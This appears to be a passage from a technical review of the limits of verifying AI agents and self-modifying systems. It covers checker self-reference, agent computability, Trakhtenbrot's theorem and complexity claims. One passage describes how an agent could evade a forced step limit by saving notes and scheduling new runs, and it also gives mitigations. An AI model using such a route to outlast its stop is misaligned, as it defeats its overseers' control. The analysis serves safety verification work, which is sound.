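Yet anyone who accepts that the checker is never wrong can prove in a few lines that the program does not halt within T steps. The program can halt only after the checker returns "will not halt in time", and if that answer is true, the program does not halt within T steps. The proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or 2^1,000,000.

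The checker has trouble with this program because the program contains the checker. An engineer verifying one particular system need not face that problem, and may be able to use a much smaller computer than the one under test. For example, a laptop could check the proof that a counter starting at zero and adding 2 never becomes odd, even if the counter is too large to fit in the laptop's memory.

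The regress can end too, if the last checker is simple enough for people to verify once and reuse. Developers of proof assistants keep the part that checks proofs small for this reason.

### Agents with files and tools

An agent is harder to verify than the language model inside it, because the surrounding software can greatly extend what the model can compute. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) compares ways of handling text that does not fit into a model's context window, with the network's size and precision held fixed.

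| What the software does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | At most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Reads from the front of a queue of tokens and adds new ones at the back | The same as a machine with memory proportional to the length of the input |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | The same as a Turing machine |

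No fixed system that uses summaries can tell, for texts of every length, whether the second half repeats the first, because a fixed-length summary cannot preserve every detail of a long text. A window of two tokens is enough for a system that uses the queue to achieve the result in the table. Cui and colleagues add that if the software can run Python programs, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whatever the network does.

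*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* constructs such an agent from networks with fixed precision, a memory and a few simple tools. Each round of its loop performs one step of a Turing machine. The paper also tests three real models on arithmetic. On expressions with 30 operations, agents that did one operation per round were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same models answering in a single reply. Developers therefore have good reasons to build agents, even though agents are harder to verify.

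The results about Turing machines assume that memory can grow without limit. Franco and Gershenson also consider agents with a limited context, limited values and a time limit on every tool. Such an agent has finitely many possible contexts, so its run either halts or repeats, and a checker can determine whether it ever makes a dangerous request, provided the checker can recognise one.

All three limits are necessary. For example, suppose an agent runs a program and makes a dangerous request only if the program finishes. A checker can predict whether the agent will make the request by running the program until the time limit, but without that limit it would have to solve the halting problem. Even with all three limits, deciding whether an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete.

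External memory also increases the number of configurations. *Neural Paging* (2026) includes both the context window and the external memory in an agent's configuration. A full context for gpt-oss-120b takes about 2.3 million bits. One gigabyte of files adds eight billion bits, which raises the number of configurations from about 10^695,125 to about 10^2,400,000,000.

Tools can also make an agent's behaviour depend on other people's computers. If an agent can read web pages, its next action may depend on text that anyone could have written. A verifier can allow for every possible page, but the property being checked may then be false or much harder to prove.

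Saved files can also let an agent get around a forced stop. Suppose an agent must stop after 1,000 steps but can save notes and schedule a new run that reads them. Every run halts, yet the agent can continue indefinitely. A proof about a run that starts with empty memory doesn't cover the second run. Developers can deal with this by erasing the memory after each run, or by keeping the step counter and the scheduler where the agent cannot change them.

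An agent can also do harm before it stops, for example by sending money in its first second. A filter therefore has to check every action before it takes effect. The filter also needs a record of earlier actions, because ten small payments may be acceptable one at a time but not together.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

When Gumbau Mezquita argued in June 2026 that a guarantee must cover all possible finite hardware, he was replying to Melo and colleagues. (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites a third version of his paper, now called *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*.)

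His argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is taller than". First-order logic is a formal language with words like "every", "some", "and" and "not". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly those first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures.

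The sentence "if the relation puts the objects in order, then some object has nothing above it" belongs on the list. For example, every group of people, whether three or three billion, includes someone with nobody taller. The sentence is false for the infinite collection of whole numbers, because every whole number has a larger one.

If a sentence is false in some finite structure, a computer can discover this by trying all structures with one object, then two, then three. If the sentence is true in every finite structure, the search never ends. In this example a short proof makes the search unnecessary, but Trakhtenbrot showed that no method can confirm every such sentence.

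The proof describes the run of a Turing machine as a table with a row for each step and a column for each cell of the tape. A sentence can require that the first row shows the starting position, each later row follows from the one before, and the last row shows that the machine has halted. A finite table that meets these requirements exists exactly when the machine halts.

The sentence "no such table exists" is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the machine runs forever. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually identify every machine that never halts. Running each machine would eventually identify those that do halt, so doing both would solve the halting problem.

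The difficulty arises because the table can be any size. If tables were limited to a thousand rows and a thousand columns, a computer could in principle try every one. For the same reason, as Gumbau Mezquita grants, the theorem does not apply to a single system on fixed hardware.

### Systems that change themselves

His argument is stronger against systems that can keep acquiring memory. If an agent rents more servers, for example, a proof for the original hardware may not cover the enlarged system.

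Developers could impose a memory limit that the agent cannot raise. They could also look for a proof that works at every size, like the argument that every group of people includes someone at least as tall as everyone else. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that would succeed for every true sentence, but it does not rule out such proofs for particular systems.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next self-modification will leave it as safe or unsafe as before. He concludes that safety can be certified permanently only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

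This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every question with an even number. Each modification adds 2 to all its answers, except that an answer of 0 becomes 1. A program that always answers 2 will answer 4 after one modification, then 6, then 8. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that the program will always be safe.

The example meets the conditions of his theorem. A safe program that answers 0 to any question becomes unsafe at the next modification, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever answers 0. The theorem therefore holds, but it does not rule out certifying the program that starts with 2.

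His point about delays is more useful in practice. If a new version starts to act before the verifier has finished checking it, it runs without any guarantee until the check is done. Proving that Aurora, a small internet controller, slows down after heavy data loss took about 4.5 hours, whereas an agent could rewrite its own instructions every few seconds. Developers can avoid this gap by making the system wait for the result or by keeping the old version in use until then.

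They can also require the system to supply a proof with every change. Gumbau Mezquita notes that these proofs are quick to check, but that the requirement would block harmless changes whose proofs are too complex.

### What P ≠ PSPACE would rule out

He also claims that, for fixed systems, some specifications can't be verified in sub-exponential time if P and PSPACE are different. This doesn't follow either. The difference would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems, but there could still be algorithms whose running time grows faster than any polynomial and slower than any exponential.

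One of these is 2^√n, where n is the size of the problem. For a problem of size 2,500, it gives 2^50 steps, which take a computer 13 days at a billion steps per second. An exponential method that takes 2^n steps would need about 10^752 steps for the same problem.

Some PSPACE-complete problems have algorithms with this kind of intermediate growth. If a program solves a PSPACE-complete problem in about 2^n steps when the description has n symbols, then padding every description with blanks to n² symbols gives a new problem that is still PSPACE-complete. In terms of the new length N, the same program takes only about 2^√N steps, although it is no faster than before. PSPACE-completeness alone therefore does not imply exponential growth.

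The mistake does not affect his trilemma between soundness, completeness and tractability, because he defines tractable as polynomial time and so needs to assume only that P ≠ PSPACE. To exclude sub-exponential methods, he would need a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which many specialists believe but nobody has proved. It states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.
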